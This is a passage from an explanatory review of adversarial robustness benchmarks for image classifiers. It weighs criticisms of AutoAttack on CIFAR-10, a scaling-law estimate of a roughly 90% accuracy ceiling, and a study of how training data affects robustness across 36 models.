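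Someone deciding what to deploy can choose any model they have the resources to run, so the right comparison is the best undefended model available to them, even if its advantage comes from more data. Bunzel's main argument is about this decision. A robust model with 84% clean accuracy may be acceptable if the alternative has 86%, but unusable if the alternative has 94%.

### Is CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack a suitable benchmark?

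Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that the usual test, AutoAttack at 8/255, is unrealistically strong. They say it changes images so much that a simple detector can catch nearly all the altered images, so the attack would seldom succeed in practice.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* attacked an undefended WRN-28-10 and trained simple classifiers to recognise attacked pictures from their spatial frequencies. AutoAttack fooled the network on every CIFAR-10 picture, but the best detector working from the pictures alone caught every attack. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack also fooled the network every time, but the same detector missed 53% and 43% of them respectively, which is close to guessing. A later revision of the paper adds that people can spot AutoAttack's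 changes too.

This objection is reasonable when robust accuracy is treated as a forecast of how often real attacks will succeed, but it is weaker when the benchmark is used to compare defences. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner look for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and their changes to an undefended network's inputs are tiny because its decision boundary is very close to them. AutoAttack may use the whole budget. A detector also does not change whether the classifier itself has adversarial examples within the budget.

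Lorenz and colleagues also left out the two most important comparisons. They did not test adversarially trained networks, on which DeepFool would need much larger and probably more visible changes. They also did not test attacks designed to evade the detector, the kind Tramèr and colleagues used successfully against The Odds are Odd.

Lorenz and colleagues' second objection is that results on small pictures may not carry over to larger ones. On ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 pixels a side, the detector missed 11% of AutoAttack's changes, and at 64 pixels it missed 4%. These figures measure detection rather than how defences rank, but the general concern is sound. Testing a defence only on CIFAR-10 does not show that it works on photographs of ordinary size, which is partly why RobustBench has an ImageNet track.

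On its website, the RobustBench team defends norm-bounded tests in general terms but does not answer these objections directly. It says that robustness to small changes also helps with transferring models to new tasks, interpreting them and resisting other kinds of change. The RobustBench paper acknowledges that such robustness is necessary but not sufficient. The benefit does not extend to every kind of change. In the team's own demonstration on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy fog, the undefended network had 74.4% accuracy, while three adversarially trained ones had between 22.0% and 38.8%. Averaged over many kinds of damage, though, adversarial training usually helps.

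Some researchers have responded by using weaker attacks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of what makes an image classifier well behaved, cites Lorenz and colleagues and uses one-step attacks and PGD for its main results. It gives the reason that AutoAttack reduces nearly every undefended network to below 10% accuracy, which makes them impossible to rank. This choice is sensible for a survey of mostly undefended models, and the study also reports AutoAttack results. It would be a mistake for testing a defence that moves decision boundaries, because gradient masking inflates measured robustness under weak attacks. Running AutoAttack with a smaller perturbation budget would separate fragile networks without that risk.

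### A ceiling near 90%

A different criticism is that nobody could reach 100% on this benchmark. The people in Bartoldson and colleagues' study, described at the start, would have labelled about 90% of the attacked pictures correctly. The same team reached a similar figure by training networks of eight sizes on generated datasets that varied in size and quality. They fitted the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

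where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches E. The team let B and E depend on the quality of the generated images. Even with perfect images and unlimited compute, the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%.

Getting close to that level by scaling alone would require about 10^30 arithmetic operations, which the team estimates would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. Further large gains will therefore have to come mostly from better methods, which could include defences that move decision boundaries.

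The exact ceiling is uncertain because it is a long extrapolation from networks that score in the low seventies or below, and it covers only WideResNets trained with one method. The agreement with the human figure is encouraging but may be partly a coincidence, because the people saw pictures designed to fool one network, and AutoAttack would produce different pictures for another.

The team proposes removing the 727 pictures that no longer fit their labels. This raises its own network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human score to 96.46%. But this network got all 727 wrong, so removing them could only raise its score. Another network might have classified some of them correctly under attack and would get no credit. To compare networks this way, evaluators would have to check the attacked pictures for each network separately. Until someone does, it is simpler to keep all 10,000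 pictures and remember that the practical maximum is below 100%.

### Training data across 36 models

Zimmerli and colleagues studied how training data affects robustness in a much wider range of models. They tested 36 image classifiers, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, against six kinds of change, including coloured geometric patterns laid over the picture, pasted objects, artistic renderings and natural damage. The attacker knew nothing about the model but could make changes of any size, as long as people could still recognise the object. On the hardest pattern, six people kept more than 93% accuracy.

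The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified pictures that a change causes the model to get wrong. It fell by about 3.2 points for each tenfold increase in training images and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. These figures partly reflect the same effect, because the models with more data also tended to be larger.

The quality of the data mattered as well as the quantity. The lowest attack success rate, 10.3%, was for the largest version of DINOv2, a model trained without labels on a carefully selected set of images. Two models trained on about 155 times as much data, mostly collected from the web, did almost as well. Most of the CLIP models in the study, which also learned from web data, were less robust than expected from the amount of data they were trained on.

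These results do not show where the decision boundary lies within 8/255 of an image. Every model was tested on the same image changes, and no attack searched for the worst one, so a model could do well on these tests and still score zero under AutoAttack. The results also come from observing existing models, which differ in architecture and training method as well as data.

The study is still a useful warning about matched baselines, because Bartoldson and colleagues found that data quality also matters under norm-bounded attacks. If a defence and its baseline each train on 50 million generated images but use different generators, the defence may look better only because its images were better.
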